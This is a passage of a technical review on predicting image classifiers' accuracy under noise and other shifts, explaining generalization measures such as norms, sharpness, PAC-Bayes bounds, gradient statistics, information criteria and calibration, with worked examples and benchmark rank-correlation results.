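Part of the scatter may arise because the test images all come from ten slides. Miller and colleagues imitated this by building test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a smaller number of CIFAR photographs of planes and cats. With one original photograph per class, $R^2$ was 0.66, and with 500 it was 0.94. CIFAR-10-P also repeats its photographs, but it has 10,000 different ones, so repetition is unlikely to be the main reason for a weak correlation there.

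Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 ImageNet-pretrained networks to study 172 pairs of clean and naturally shifted datasets. Shifted accuracy rose linearly with clean accuracy on only some pairs. On others, networks with almost the same clean accuracy differed widely on shifted data, all networks failed on shifted data, or the two accuracies had no visible relation. Still, clean classification error predicted shifted error better than any other in-distribution measure they computed, including calibration and resistance to adversarial attacks.

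Wenzel and colleagues also tested each network on copies of its clean test set altered with 17 types of corruption. A factor analysis, which groups quantities that vary together, placed accuracy on corrupted images under the same factor as clean accuracy. Accuracy under natural shift had an additional factor of its own. Corrupted images therefore seem to be a poor substitute for natural shifts, and a measure that predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10-C well may be of little use for predicting accuracy on images from a new hospital or camera.

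Studies disagree most sharply over whether higher clean accuracy can go with lower shifted accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues never saw a decreasing trend and recommend maximizing clean accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports such trends on several real datasets. The paper adds that studies that select models by clean performance will necessarily miss the best models in these cases, and so will not notice the pattern.

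The choice of models may explain part of the conflict. Wenzel and colleagues used four combinations of learning rate and training length, chosen from a larger search to include the best performers for each architecture. Such a pool may contain few networks that give up clean accuracy for shifted accuracy. Their result supports using clean accuracy as the default for choosing among conventionally trained networks, but it is weaker evidence that no better network exists outside the pool.

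## Computing the other measures from a trained network

Two networks with the same clean accuracy can differ by many points under noise, so predicting that difference requires another measure. Nakai and colleagues compute forty candidate measures for each run. Many come from the clean-image benchmark they extended, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), although some of these have the same name but a different formula.

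| Family | Measures | What the computation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Size and output | 5 | architecture, weights, outputs on training images |
| Norms and margins | 10 | weights before and after training, outputs on training images |
| Sharpness | 12 | weights, training loss after small changes to them |
| Gradients | 5 | derivatives of the training loss |
| Information criteria | 3 | parameter count, or derivatives for each training image |
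| Calibration | 5 | outputs on training images, training labels |

For almost every measure, the expectation is that a larger value goes with a larger gap.

A network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Below, $\theta$ is the list of all $d$ trained weights, $\theta_0$ is the same list before training, $N$ is the number of training images and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss.

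### Size and output statistics

The simplest measure is $d$. Under classical theory, a larger network should overfit more because it can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. The VC dimension formalizes this capacity as the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Its exact value can't be determined for deep networks, so Nakai and colleagues use an upper bound that depends on the network's depth, width and filter size.

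Neither number can rank runs of one fixed architecture. Every ResNetV2-32 in the benchmark has the same number of trainable parameters, whatever its learning rate, batch size or dropout, so all pairs of runs tie. The published rank correlations for parameter count on ResNetV2-32 are therefore exactly zero. Only the sweep for NiN (Network in Network, a small convolutional design) varies depth and width. The average of −0.060 over the three architectures combines a score of −0.179 on NiN with zeros from the other two, where the measure is not tested, so it can be mistaken for a weak effect in all three. Learning rate cannot affect the VC bound, but the bound has tiny nonzero scores on NiN for changes in learning rate, probably because rounding errors broke some exact ties.

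Two measures use only the network's outputs. With $p_i[k]$ for the probability of class $k$ on training image $i$, and $y_i$ for the correct class,

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln p_i[y_i], \qquad \text{negative entropy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_k p_i[k]\ln p_i[k]$$

Unlike cross-entropy, negative entropy needs no labels. It measures how concentrated the predicted probabilities are, so it is highest for a confident network. Suppose a network assigns 0.99 to the correct class and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. Its cross-entropy on that image is 0.010 and its negative entropy is −0.078. If it assigns 0.90 instead, the values are 0.105 and −0.545. On well-fitted images, the two measures therefore rank networks in nearly opposite orders, and the run with the lowest cross-entropy is often also the one with the highest negative entropy.

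Training length affects how to interpret both measures. Jiang and colleagues stopped each run when its cross-entropy reached 0.01. They had noticed that after a fixed number of passes through the data, some networks fit the training images more closely than others, and cross-entropy alone then predicts the clean gap well. Nakai and colleagues train every run for 100 passes, so differences in fit remain in their pool. Any measure built from the loss or its derivatives may partly reflect those differences.

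### Norms and margins

The norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and the distance from the initial weights $\theta_0$ is $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2$. A network can represent fewer functions if its weights stay close to their initial values, so several theoretical bounds on the clean gap grow with this distance. Computing the distance requires a saved copy of the initial weights.

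A weakness of norms is that they can change when a classifier's answers do not. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose answers stay the same when its weights $\theta$ are doubled. Its training rule picks the $\theta$ with the smallest norm for which $y\,\theta^\top x$ is at least 1 on every training example. As long as that rule fixes the scale, a bound based on $\lVert\theta\rVert$ can follow the true error. Rescaling the weights after training changes the bound but not the error.

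The margin of an image is its correct-class logit minus the largest other logit. It is positive when the network is right, and when it is large, a disturbance must change the logits more to change the answer. Nakai and colleagues use $1/q_{0.10}$ as the measure, where $q_{0.10}$ is the 10th percentile of the margins over the training images. They chose this percentile to reflect the hardest images without depending on a single outlier.

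If a network misclassifies more than a tenth of its training images, $q_{0.10}$ and its inverse are negative. Choosing the network with the smallest inverse would then favor a badly fitted network with $q_{0.10}=-2$ (inverse −0.5) over one with $q_{0.10}=10$ (inverse 0.1). Jiang and colleagues use $1/q_{0.10}^2$, which avoids negative values but gives the same result for −2 and +2. Neither problem arises if all the runs being compared fit their training images.

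Margins also grow when the weights do, so another measure divides the norm by the margin, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2/|q_{0.10}|$. The division removes the effect of scale only in a network with one layer. Doubling all the weights of a three-layer network without bias terms doubles the norm and multiplies every logit by $2^3=8$, so the ratio falls to a quarter even though the predictions stay the same.

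Spectral norms treat the layers separately. The spectral norm $\lVert W_\ell\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which layer $\ell$ can lengthen its input. In a plain chain of layers, the product limits how far an image change $\delta$ can move the logits:

$$\lVert z(x+\delta)-z(x)\rVert \le \Big(\prod_\ell \lVert W_\ell\rVert_2\Big)\lVert\delta\rVert$$

This limit is very loose, though it seems a direct reason to expect these measures to predict accuracy on altered images. Suppose each of three layers has a spectral norm of 3 and an image has a margin of 10. The product of the norms is 27, and the difference between two logits can change by at most $27\sqrt2$ times the length of $\delta$, so no $\delta$ shorter than 0.26 can change the answer. CIFAR images have 3,072 pixel values. If these run from 0 to 1, even faint Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a length of about 2.8,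 which is too long for the guarantee to cover.

Implementations of the same measure also differ. Jiang and colleagues compute the norm of each convolution as an operation on whole images, while Nakai and colleagues flatten its filters into a matrix and estimate the norm of that matrix. The two norms can differ, and the inequality holds only for the first. The path norm differs even more. The older benchmark computes it by squaring every weight and feeding the network an image of ones. The newer one uses $\sum_\ell \ln\lVert W_\ell\rVert_F$, where $\lVert W_\ell\rVert_F$ is the root of the sum of squared weights in layer $\ell$. This sum ranks runs in the same order as the product of the $\lVert W_\ell\rVert_F$, which Jiang and colleagues treat as a separate measure.

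Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show how much such numbers can vary for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 networks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 100,000 on the smallest training sets and fell as the sets grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1, while test error barely changed. Under Adam, the path norm also kept rising after the network had fitted every training image. A plausible cause is that larger logits still lower the cross-entropy loss once all the answers are right, so training can keep increasing the weights without changing an answer.

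### Sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds

Researchers usually justify measuring how steeply the training loss rises around the trained weights $\theta$ by assuming that the loss on new images, as a function of the weights, is a slightly displaced copy of the training loss. If the training loss is flat around $\theta$, a small displacement changes the loss at $\theta$ very little. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) notes that many researchers expect flatness to help on shifted data for the same reason.

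One-step sharpness, which comes from a training method called sharpness-aware minimization, changes the weights by a distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\text{sharpness} = L\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}\right)-L(\theta)$$

Take an invented network with two weights and loss $L(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12(3w_1^2+w_2^2)$, with training stopped at $(0.1,\,0.4)$.

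1. The loss there is $\tfrac12(0.03+0.16)=0.095$.
2. The gradient is $(3w_1,\,w_2)=(0.3,\,0.4)$, which has length 0.5.
3. Dividing by that length gives the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$.
4. A step of $\rho=0.1$ leads to $(0.16,\,0.48)$, where the loss is 0.1536.
5. The sharpness is $0.1536-0.095=0.0586$.

One step increases the loss by 0.0586, close to the 0.0596 increase at the worst point at distance 0.1. Of that 0.0586, 0.05 is $\rho$ times the length of the gradient, and only 0.0086 comes from curvature. Away from an exact minimum, then, one-step sharpness mostly measures gradient size. Nakai and colleagues compute it on small batches of images and average the results. A small batch usually has a sizeable gradient even when the gradient over all images is close to zero, so runs can be compared fairly only if they all use the same batch size.

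Measures of curvature use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the example, its diagonal is $(3, 1)$ and its other entries are zero. The largest eigenvalue, 3, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The trace, $3+1=4$, determines the average effect of noise on the weights. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every weight raises the expected loss by about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$. For a million weights, the Hessian would have $10^{12}$ entries, but Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace without forming the matrix. It averages $v^\top Hv$ over vectors $v$ with random entries of ±1, which requires only products of the Hessian with a vector.

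A third approach adds random noise to the weights and records the rise in loss. Adding equal noise to all weights is a crude test, because noise of 0.1 hardly affects a weight of 5 but can reverse the sign of a weight of 0.01. Several measures therefore scale the noise to the weights. In `sharpness.magflat`, each weight $w$ becomes approximately $w(1+rz)$, with $z$ drawn from a standard Gaussian and $r$ fixed, and the score is the largest loss increase over several draws. The measure `sharpness.magnitude` scales the noise to the spread of weights in each layer and multiplies the loss increase by $\lVert\theta\rVert/\sqrt d$. A variant multiplies by $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert/\sqrt d$ instead, but uses $\lVert\theta\rVert/\sqrt d$ if the initial weights are missing, so results reported under the variant's name can mix two measures when some saved files are missing.

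Jiang and colleagues instead search for the largest disturbance that keeps training error at or below 10 percent. A network that tolerates only a small disturbance is sharp. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change how much a given disturbance raises the error rate, which is their criterion, but it can greatly change how much a fixed disturbance raises cross-entropy.

PAC-Bayes bounds turn tolerance to noise into a guarantee. Instead of one network, they consider a distribution $Q$ of networks around the trained weights and compare it with a distribution $P$ fixed before training. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average error on new images from the training distribution is at most

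$$\hat{R}_Q+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\hat R_Q$ is the average training error of networks drawn from $Q$, and the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. If both are Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$ per weight, centred on $\theta$ and $\theta_0$, the divergence is $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. Suppose $N$ is 40,000 and the distance from initialization is 20. A flat network that tolerates $\sigma=0.1$ has a divergence of 20,000 and a square root of about 0.5. A sharper one that tolerates only 0.05 has 80,000 and about 1.0, so its bound allows an error of 100 percent. That is worthless as a guarantee, yet it still ranks the networks. The guarantee also requires new images of the same kind as the training images. Nothing in the theorem extends it to blurred or noisy ones.

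In the published tables, `pac.bayes.magnitude` has identical scores to `magnitude`, the norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_2$, for every target and architecture listed. Judging from the formula, the likely reason is that the divergence grows with $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ if $P$ is centred on zero and $\sigma$ is the same for all runs. If noise also barely changes the training error, the whole bound ranks runs by their norm. Agreement between the two measures is therefore not independent evidence for either.

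### Rescaling weights without changing the function

Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses this symmetry to build equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharp minima.

The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers. For a single training example with input 1 and target 1, the output is $w_1w_2$ when both weights are positive, and the squared-error loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ both fit perfectly and give the same output for every input. At a perfect fit, the diagonal of the Hessian is $(w_2^2,\,w_1^2)$, so the trace is 2 for $(1,1)$ and 100.01 for $(10,0.1)$.

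Noise proportional to each weight solves this problem, because the output $w_1(1+rz_1)\,w_2(1+rz_2)$ depends only on the product $w_1w_2$. Multiplying the result by $\lVert\theta\rVert/\sqrt d$, as `sharpness.magnitude` does, brings the problem back, because the factor is 1 for $(1,1)$ and 7.1 for $(10,0.1)$.

Ordinary training can also change the scale of the weights. A network's normalization layers cancel any scaling of the weights just before them. Zhang and Louis prove that in scale-invariant networks, a run with constant learning rate and weight decay makes the same predictions at every step as another run whose learning rate grows exponentially. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can still differ by orders of magnitude between the two runs. Jiang and colleagues reduce the problem by merging each normalization layer into the preceding convolution before computing any measures.

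Removing the effect of scale does not make a measure predictive. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* examined versions of sharpness that are unaffected by rescaling and found that they correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization.

### Gradients with respect to images and weights

The input-gradient norm is $\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert$, the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Comparing it with sharpness takes two first-order expansions, one for a small change $\delta$ in the image and one for a small change $\epsilon$ in the weights:

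$$L(x+\delta;\theta)\approx L(x;\theta)+\delta^\top\nabla_xL, \qquad L(x;\theta+\epsilon)\approx L(x;\theta)+\epsilon^\top\nabla_\theta L$$

Noise, blur and fog change the image $x$ but not the trained weights, so the gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ gives the first-order effect of a small corruption. The worst change of length $r$ raises the loss by about $r\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert$. Independent pixel noise with standard deviation $s$ changes the loss by a random amount with standard deviation of about $s\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert$. The first-order effects of noise average to zero, so the mean rise in loss depends on second derivatives. Neither approximation holds for severe corruptions.

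Weight sharpness has a connection to image changes, but an indirect one. Let the first layer compute $Wx$, and let $a$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that result. The chain rule gives $\nabla_xL=W^\top a$ and $\nabla_WL=a\,x^\top$, and therefore

$$\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert\le\lVert W\rVert_2\,\frac{\lVert\nabla_WL\rVert_F}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

A small weight gradient thus limits the image gradient, but the limit also depends on the spectral norm of the first layer and the norm $\lVert x\rVert$ of the image. An image change $\delta$ is also equivalent to a change $E$ in the first-layer weights $W$, since $W(x+\delta)=(W+E)x$ with $E=W\delta x^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$. However, $E$ is different for every image, whereas sharpness applies one weight change to a whole batch. A network can therefore be insensitive to shared weight changes and still be sensitive to noise, which is equivalent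 to a different weight change for each image.

The input gradient also has a scaling problem. With two classes and a margin $m$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ and its image gradient has length $\lVert\nabla_xm\rVert/(1+e^{m})$. If $m=2$ and $\lVert\nabla_xm\rVert=1$, this length is 0.119. Multiplying all logits by five raises $m$ to 10 and $\lVert\nabla_xm\rVert$ to 5, and the length drops to 0.00023, about 500 times smaller. The network's predictions stay the same on every image, noisy or not. A low input-gradient norm can therefore result from high confidence rather than robustness.

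Gradient noise is the variation of the weight gradient from one batch to the next. If $g_{b,i}$ is the derivative for weight $i$ on batch $b$, and $\bar g_i$ is its average over $B$ batches, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_i=\frac1B\sum_{b}(g_{b,i}-\bar g_i)^2$$

High gradient variance at the end of training means that different batches would still change the weights in different directions, so the solution probably depends on which images were in the training set. Jiang and colleagues regard low variance as a type of flatness. The gradient noise scale is the average of $\mathrm{Var}_i / (\bar g_i^2 + \epsilon)$ over the weights, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Near the end of training, many $\bar g_i$ are almost zero, so a few weights with tiny denominators can dominate the average.

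The `flatness.proxy` measure also overlaps with gradient variance, although Nakai and colleagues class it as a sharpness measure. It is based on the mean squared gradient, which equals $\mathrm{Var}_i+\bar g_i^2$. For a fitted network with small $\bar g_i$, this is almost the gradient variance, and if the proxy averages over weights, the two measures give nearly the same ranking. The published scores for the two measures are very close.

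### Information criteria

Statisticians developed information criteria to compare models without a test set. A model fits its training data better than new data, so the criteria add a penalty for the expected difference. Nakai and colleagues use only the penalties as measures.

The Akaike criterion (AIC) has the penalty $2d$, so it ranks runs exactly as parameter count does and ties on every pair of runs with the same architecture. Norm over margin also appears under two names in the benchmark. Because of these two duplicates and `pac.bayes.magnitude`, the forty names give at most 37 different rankings.

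Takeuchi's criterion (TIC) replaces the count with an effective number of parameters and does not assume that the model family contains the true distribution. The full version requires inverting a $d\times d$ matrix, so Nakai and colleagues use only diagonals:

$$\text{TIC penalty}\approx\sum_{j}\frac{J_j}{H_j+\varepsilon}$$

Here $J_j$ is the average squared derivative for weight $j$ over single images, $H_j$ is the second derivative of the loss, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A weight adds much to the penalty if its derivatives on individual images are large but the overall loss curves only slightly as the weight changes. With the second derivatives 3 and 1 from the sharpness example, and assumed squared derivatives of 0.3 and 0.5, the penalty is $0.1+0.5=0.6$, compared with an actual count of 2 weights. Rescaling the layers multiplies $J_j$ and $H_j$ by the same factor, so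 apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, this measure avoids the problem with sharpness. But second derivatives in deep networks can be close to zero or negative, which makes the ratio unstable.

The widely applicable criterion (WAIC) applies to models such as neural networks, where the assumptions behind AIC and TIC fail. It draws many plausible versions of the weights and measures how much the log-probability of each correct label varies:

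$$\text{WAIC penalty}=2\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big[\ln p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

Nakai and colleagues produce those versions differently depending on the run. For runs trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, they leave dropout on while they measure. For runs without it, they add noise to the weights. Comparing a run at dropout 0 with one at 0.5 therefore compares two kinds of variation, and part of the difference in the penalty may come from the procedure.

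The theory behind all three penalties concerns new data of the same kind as the training data. Using them to predict accuracy on corrupted images relies on the looser idea that a network heavily dependent on individual training images may also be fragile in other ways.

### Calibration

A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Overconfidence can become more visible on corrupted images, which is one reason to try calibration as a predictor of accuracy on them.

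Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts images into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here are 100 invented images in three bins:

| Confidence range | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Weighted difference |
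|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.075. Underconfidence in the first row and overconfidence in the others count equally. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest difference, 0.15. The measure `reliability.diagram` is the unweighted average of the three differences, 0.10. Adaptive calibration error bins the images separately for each class, with an equal number of images in each bin.

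On training data, a few images can change MCE a lot, because a fitted network is almost always confident and the lower bins are nearly empty. If one image out of 40,000 is alone in its bin and the network misclassifies it with a confidence of 0.6, MCE is at least 0.6. The same image adds 0.000015 to ECE.

Nakai and colleagues compute ECE on the training images. If a network classifies all of them correctly, accuracy is 1 in every bin, and ECE is 1 minus the average confidence. More generally, ECE cannot exceed cross-entropy on the same images, because the difference between confidence and correctness is $1-p[y]$ for a correct answer and at most $1-p[y]$ for a wrong one, and $1-p[y]$ is at most $-\ln p[y]$. In a pool limited to cross-entropies of 0.01 or less, training ECE is also at most 0.01, so it may largely repeat what cross-entropy already shows. Nakai and colleagues therefore also test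 calibration after statistically removing the effects of cross-entropy and training error.

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a number $T$ and recomputes the ECE. This doesn't change the network's answers, but a $T$ above 1 lowers its confidence. For example, two logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88 at $T=1$ and 0.73 at $T=2$. Nakai and colleagues choose the $T$ that minimizes cross-entropy on the training data. If the network classifies every training image correctly, no $T$ is best, because a smaller $T$ always lowers the loss. The result then depends on where the numerical search stops.

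The ranking of networks by ECE can reverse on held-out images. Suppose two networks classify all training images and 90 percent of validation images correctly. The first has an average confidence of 0.990 on training images and 0.96 on validation images, and the second has 0.999 and 0.98. Their training ECEs are 0.010 and 0.001, so the second network looks better calibrated. If both are overconfident in every validation bin, their validation ECEs are 0.06 and 0.08, so the first looks better calibrated. The published results for ECE use the training version, so they don't show how well validation ECE would predict accuracy on corrupted images.

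## Scoring a measure by rank correlation

Nakai and colleagues use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the runs, to score how well each measure ranks them. For accuracy lost under noise, their best measures order about 60 to 65 percent of comparable pairs of runs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Kendall's tau and the granulated score

Kendall's tau compares the runs two at a time. A pair counts +1 if the run with the larger measure also has the larger gap, −1 if it has the smaller gap, and 0 if the two runs tie on either quantity. With $\mu_i$ for the measure and $g_i$ for the gap of run $i$, tau is the average over all pairs of $n$ runs:

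$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i-g_j)$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 when the two orders agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.5 means that 75 percent of pairs are in the right order.

Here are four invented runs that differ in depth and learning rate:

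| Run | Depth | Learning rate | Measure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 18 |

The measure agrees with the gap on four of the six pairs (1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4) and disagrees on two (1–2 and 3–4), so tau is $(4-2)/6 = 0.33$. Tau is positive only because the measure captures the effect of depth. The four pairs it orders correctly all differ in depth, and two of them also differ in learning rate. At both depths, a higher learning rate lowers the gap but raises the measure, so the measure gets the effect of learning rate backwards.

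Jiang and colleagues introduced the granulated score Ψ, which excludes those mixed pairs. It computes tau only within groups of runs that differ in a single hyperparameter, then averages over the groups. The example has four such groups. Tau is +1 in the two where only depth varies (1–3 and 2–4) and −1 in the two where only the learning rate varies (1–2 and 3–4), so Ψ is 0.

With more hyperparameters the difference can be large. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that captured depth perfectly but ranked networks of equal depth at random would have a tau of 0.362 in their experiment and a Ψ of only 0.11. When they repeated the experiment on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a real measure, the input-gradient norm, had a tau of 0.64 over all networks and a Ψ of 0.22. It ordered networks of different depth almost perfectly (0.996) but scored −0.23 when only the learning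 rate varied.

Ψ does not establish a cause either. Even within a group, the one hyperparameter that varies may change both the measure and the gap, with no direct link between them. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated how much knowing whether the measure rises or falls helps to predict whether the gap does, given up to two hyperparameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best measures reached only about 0.05.

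### The benchmark on clean images

Jiang and colleagues built their networks on the NiN design and varied seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. Three values of each gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations on CIFAR-10. Five repetitions and the SVHN experiment brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. The target was the clean gap. They discarded networks that did not reach a training cross-entropy of 0.01. They did not use augmentation, because networks trained with it often could not reach that loss and also generalized better. Any measure of training loss would therefore have ranked the networks correctly just by separating those trained with augmentation from the rest.

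They tested more than 40 measures. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Measure | Ψ | Tau over all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, with disturbances scaled to the weights | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.398 | 0.400 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.360 | 0.293 |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 0.373 |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.292 | 0.311 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.147 | 0.149 |
| Parameter count | −0.154 | −0.175 |
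| Distance from initialization | −0.341 | −0.263 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.434 | −0.537 |

Sharpness did best, and several measures motivated by theory did worse than guessing. Networks with larger values of the spectral-norm bound overfitted less, whichever of the seven hyperparameters varied, although the theory behind the bound suggests they should overfit more. One could still use the bound for prediction by reversing its sign, but the theory would no longer be a reason to trust it.

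To show what a good score would be, Jiang and colleagues also scored the true gap with random noise added. Ψ was 0.487 when the noise had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and 0.256 when it was 5 points. The best sharpness measure thus ranked networks slightly better than the true gap with 2 points of noise. Simple rules of thumb could do better still, though each works for only one hyperparameter. Where only dropout varied, the rule that more dropout means a smaller gap scored 0.969, while the same sharpness measure scored 0.148.

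### The runs of the newer benchmark

Nakai and colleagues trained three architectures: SimpleCNN, which has three convolutional layers, ResNetV2-32 and NiN. The grids were as follows:

| Hyperparameter | SimpleCNN and ResNetV2-32 | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD, RMSProp, Adam | SGD, RMSProp, Adam |
| Learning rate for SGD | 5 values, 0.0032 to 0.32 | 3 values, 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Learning rate for the others | 5 values, 0.000032 to 0.0032 | 3 values, 0.0001 to 0.001 |
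| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.0001, 0.0005 | 0, 0.0005 |
| Depth | fixed | 2, 8 |
| Width | fixed | 2, 8 |
| Random seeds | 5 | 5 |

The grids contain 1,800 combinations of settings and seed for SimpleCNN, 1,800 for ResNetV2-32 and 2,160 for NiN, or 5,760 in all. The published count of finished run records is higher, at 12,975, probably because SimpleCNN has a separate set of records for each of five corruption severities. That would give 12,960 records, 15 fewer than the published count. The benchmark therefore probably covers fewer than half as many distinct training configurations as it has run records.

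Each architecture has five targets: the clean gap, the train-to-shifted gap on CIFAR-10-C and on CIFAR-10-P, and the clean-to-shifted drop on each. Shifted accuracy itself is not a target. The published correlations also omit clean validation accuracy, so we cannot tell from them whether any measure ranks runs better than that simple baseline.

The two benchmarks average their groups differently. Jiang and colleagues first average within each hyperparameter and then over the seven hyperparameters, so each counts equally. Nakai and colleagues average over all groups at once. A hyperparameter with few values forms more groups, because the same runs divide into smaller sets, and it therefore counts more. The SimpleCNN grid has 582 groups:

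| Hyperparameter that varies | Groups | Share of Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 180 | 31% |
| Weight decay | 120 | 21% |
| Optimizer | 120 | 21% |
| Batch size | 90 | 15% |
| Learning rate | 72 | 12% |

A measure that predicts well mainly when the learning rate varies will therefore have a low Ψ here. One example is adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in loss per unit of step length across several step lengths. For the train-to-shifted gap on CIFAR-10-P, its average score is 0.48 where only the learning rate varies and its tau over all runs is 0.50, but its Ψ is 0.24.

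### Two versions of Gaussian noise

The CIFAR-10-P correlations cover only Gaussian noise at severity 3. For CIFAR-10-C, the study's appendix gives severities 1 to 5 for SimpleCNN but doesn't list the corruption types. Nakai and colleagues used Gaussian noise for both datasets in their transfer test between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P. The CIFAR-10-C correlations probably use the same results as that test, and if so, they cover only Gaussian noise, one of the 15 corruption types.

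The scores are therefore evidence only about noise, not about fog, blur or JPEG compression. Good results on both benchmarks are not independent confirmations, because both add the same kind of noise to the same photographs. It is also easier to find useful new measures for Gaussian noise than for fog, because clean accuracy leaves much more unexplained under noise.

The five severities can't have formed separate groups, because SimpleCNN has the same number of groups as ResNetV2-32. If runs tested at different severities shared a group, many comparisons would mostly reflect noise strength, and the scores would move towards zero. The results fit this explanation. For one-step sharpness and the train-to-shifted gap, SimpleCNN has a Ψ of 0.08 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.27 on CIFAR-10-P, while the two scores are much closer for the other architectures. The pooled CIFAR-10-C scores may therefore be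 too low.

### Pooled scores

The pooled Ψ of a measure is the plain average of its scores on the three architectures. A positive value means runs with a larger measure tend to have a larger gap or drop.

| Measure | Clean gap | Train-to-shifted gap, C | Train-to-shifted gap, P | Drop, C | Drop, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sharpness.magnitude.init` | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| One-step sharpness | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
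| Adaptive sharpness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Final gradient variance | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Expected calibration error | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
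| Distance from initialization | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

A measure that predicts well on clean images does not reliably predict well on noisy ones. The path norm is among the five best measures for the clean gap but has slightly negative scores for both train-to-shifted gaps. The input-gradient norm and the final gradient variance are useless for the clean gap but among the better measures under noise. For 22 of the forty measures, the scores for the clean gap and the train-to-shifted gap on CIFAR-10-C have opposite signs, although some of those scores are very close to zero. The sharpness measures are the main exception, since most of them have positive scores for both.

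Part of the path norm's apparent reversal may come from missing values. On ResNetV2-32, one norm measure has only 43 valid groups instead of 582. That measure is almost certainly the path norm, because the path norm's score for weight decay there is exactly 1 for every target, which would be very unlikely over 120 groups.

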